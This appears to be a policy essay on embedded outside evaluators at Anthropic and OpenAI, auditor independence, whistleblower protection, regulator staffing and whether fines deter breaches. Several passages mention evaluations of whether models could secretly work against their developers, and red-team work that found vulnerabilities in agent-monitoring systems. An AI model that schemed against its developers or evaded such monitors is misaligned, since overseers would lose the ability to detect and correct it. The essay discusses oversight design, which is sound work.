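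Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and the others have weaker rights. Those in the middle tier get more information than those in the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

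OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations on narrower terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and will assess the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

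Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing agreed claims about specific models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees the researchers may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unflattering.

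Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report it. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

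Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both statements.

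Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, because an ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission for each colleague they talk to.

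Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The arrangement also resembles the use of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but those inspectors have powers that the evaluators lack.

| | Resident inspector at an American reactor | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them | The NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access to staff | Staff across the plant | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI |
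| What they check | Whether the operator follows its licence and the NRC's rules | How risky the company's models and practices are | Agreed claims about specific models |
| What can follow from a serious finding | More inspection, a fine or an order to shut down | A published report | A published report |

The NRC and METR are also funded differently. The NRC collects most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but a company can't choose its inspector or withhold the inspector's salary. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also received about $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August. METR therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, though it can stay only with Anthropic's permission.

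An evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to soften its criticism, but there is some evidence that METR has resisted this pressure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR complained, among other things, that Anthropic relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR its highest level of access five months later.

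Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Six people working full time would put in about 12,000 hours a year, roughly six times the baseline inspection hours for a site with two reactors before the recent cuts. But a reactor changes slowly, and the NRC has decades of experience deciding what to inspect. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they rated the agents' judgement "significantly worse" than that of human researchers.

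No published agreement gives evaluators the job of checking whether a company is keeping a regulator's conditions. To find out whether only approved organisations were using Mythos 5, Commerce would need an inspector to compare the live accounts with the approved list. But account records are presumably part of the customer data that METR can't see, so its six staff could work at Anthropic every day without noticing an unapproved customer. They could more easily check that the required classifiers are running, because classifier settings needn't contain anything about customers. A regulator could ask Anthropic to let METR confirm the settings, and send someone else to check the accounts.

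### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

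About half the factories kept the old system. The others got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the share in the repeat measurements was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they visited also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' individual honesty.

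Under the White House accord, six AI companies promised in September to have an outside auditor. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will have the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. A regulator could instead collect a fee from each company, pay the auditors itself and assign them to companies. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how well any one of them would work alone.

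Randomly assigning auditors would be the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, but only a handful of organisations can assess a leading AI model, and some already work for several developers. Companies would also object to an auditor who had just come from a competitor. The regulator could still choose each company's auditor and limit how long an auditor stays with one company.

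The repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests and compare the results. It would need the same version of the model and classifiers, because the developer might have changed them since the first visit. The developer would have to keep a copy of each audited version, and the regulator would need its hash to confirm that nobody had altered it.

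### Employees who report a breach

Employees may be the only people who know about a breach that leaves few records, such as a secret fine-tuning job. A dispute at OpenAI in October showed how risky it can be for them to talk to outsiders.

On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said the company had told him he was losing that job because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing.

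Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes their posts. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that the three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees, saying they feared the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking freely.

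OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns and said it had never dismissed an employee for raising them. It also said that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Financial Express reported the statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

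OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, so outsiders can't compare its findings with the researchers' account. Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while doing work that required them to share information. Either way, an OpenAI employee now has a good reason to get written permission before answering an evaluator's question. The people on Apollo's list of approved staff have that permission, but OpenAI decides who is on the list.

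Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 forbids developers to punish California employees who work on risk if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Outside evaluators are not on the list, so an engineer who tells METR about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the attorney general.

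A broader California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of a statute or regulation to a government agency. It might not protect someone who reports that Anthropic has broken one of the commitments Lutnick recorded when he lifted the controls, because it isn't clear that those commitments have legal force.

The EU's AI Office runs an online channel for whistleblowers. Since August 2026, EU law has protected them from retaliation if EU law governs their employment contracts. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise not to retaliate and to remind staff of their protections every year. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, so many of the people most likely to know about a breach probably don't have contracts governed by EU law.

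A regulator could fill the gaps when it writes the conditions. It could require the company to treat the regulator and any embedded evaluator as protected recipients, and to show the conditions to every employee who works on the model. An engineer who doesn't know that a classifier is compulsory has no reason to report that someone switched it off.

### The staff a regulator would need

For one model, the routine work might take about as many hours as the NRC's baseline inspection of a two-reactor site before the cuts. The table uses sample sizes from the earlier examples and invented times for each task.

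| Task | Workload | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the files of approved users | 300 a quarter, 15 minutes each | 300 |
| Reading answers flagged in tests of the safeguards | 300 a quarter, 15 minutes each | 300 |
| Tracing unexplained loads of the weights | 15 a month, 4 hours each | 720 |
| Reviewing changes to classifiers and endpoints | 8 hours a week | 416 |
| Interviewing staff | 20 interviews, 10 hours each with preparation | 200 |
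| Total | | 1,936 |

The total leaves out the work of writing the tests, building the tools and investigating serious incidents. One person could perhaps find the time, but probably wouldn't have all the skills. The regulator needs an engineer who knows how data centres run models to trace an instance of the weights being loaded, and a biologist to judge a flagged answer about a virus. It also needs statisticians, investigators who can interview people, and lawyers. It could share these specialists among several companies, as the NRC's regional offices do among nuclear plants.

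People with the skills to do this checking are scarce, and AI companies can usually pay them more. In late 2025, California's attorney general planned to hire one AI expert and a number of "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A regulator that borrows staff from AI companies will get the right skills, but will have to keep those staff off cases involving the companies they came from.

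A few skilled people can still find a lot. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In March, one METR employee had found several in Anthropic's system, also in three weeks.

The regulator also has to protect what it collects, because customer lists and tests of biological safeguards would be valuable to thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator that held the weights of several companies' models would be a much more attractive target, which is another reason to inspect the models inside the companies' data centres.

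### Whether a fine outweighs the gain

A company that considers only money will comply with a condition if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that someone detects the breach and the regulator imposes the fine. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €10 billion. The largest fine under Article 101 is 3% of that, or €300 million. If the chance of detection is 10% and every detected breach leads to the maximum fine, the expected penalty is €30 million.

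Now suppose the company could add 1% to its annual turnover by opening a restricted model to everyone a month early. This would bring in €100 million, and if half were left after running costs, the gain would be €50 million. The company would be €20 million better off on average if it broke the condition. To remove the advantage, the regulator would need a detection probability of at least

50 / 300 ≈ 17%.

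If the regulator usually imposed only a third of the maximum, the probability of detection would have to be 50%. If the gain were more than €300 million, the fine would be too small even if detection were certain.

American state fines are smaller. SB 53's expected fine is $100,000, at $1 million per violation and the same 10% chance of detection. California's suit against OpenAI asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted eighty incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. The state also asks the court to make OpenAI change its conduct and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which might cost more than the fines.

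People often reply that suspension and lost trust cost companies more than fines do. In the European example, turnover is about €190 million a week. If all of it came from the suspended model and half were left after running costs, a three-week suspension would cost nearly €290 million, about as much as the maximum fine. Adding this loss to the fine raises the expected penalty to about €59 million, slightly more than the €50 million gain.

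This reply is partly right. Commerce did force Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks, so the threat is believable. But a suspension cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong, and a government that relies on the model may hesitate to suspend it. A suspension, like a fine, also happens only if someone detects the breach, so the company will discount it in the same way. The same is true of lost trust. Volkswagen's diesel scandal cost it more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and other expenses, yet the company had cheated for years, presumably because the people responsible didn't expect to be caught.

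Raising the chance of detection therefore does more than raising the fine. If random checks gave the regulator a 95% chance of finding the breach, the expected fine alone would rise from €30 million to €285 million. For breaches that checks rarely find, the regulator depends on employees. Suppose three people know about a breach, each has a 20% chance of reporting it, and the inspector's own checks have a 10% chance of finding it. If these chances are independent, the probability that the regulator learns of the breach is

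1 − 0.9 × 0.8³ ≈ 54%,

which gives an expected fine of about €160 million. If fear of dismissal cut each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the probability would fall to about 23% and the expected fine to less than €70 million.
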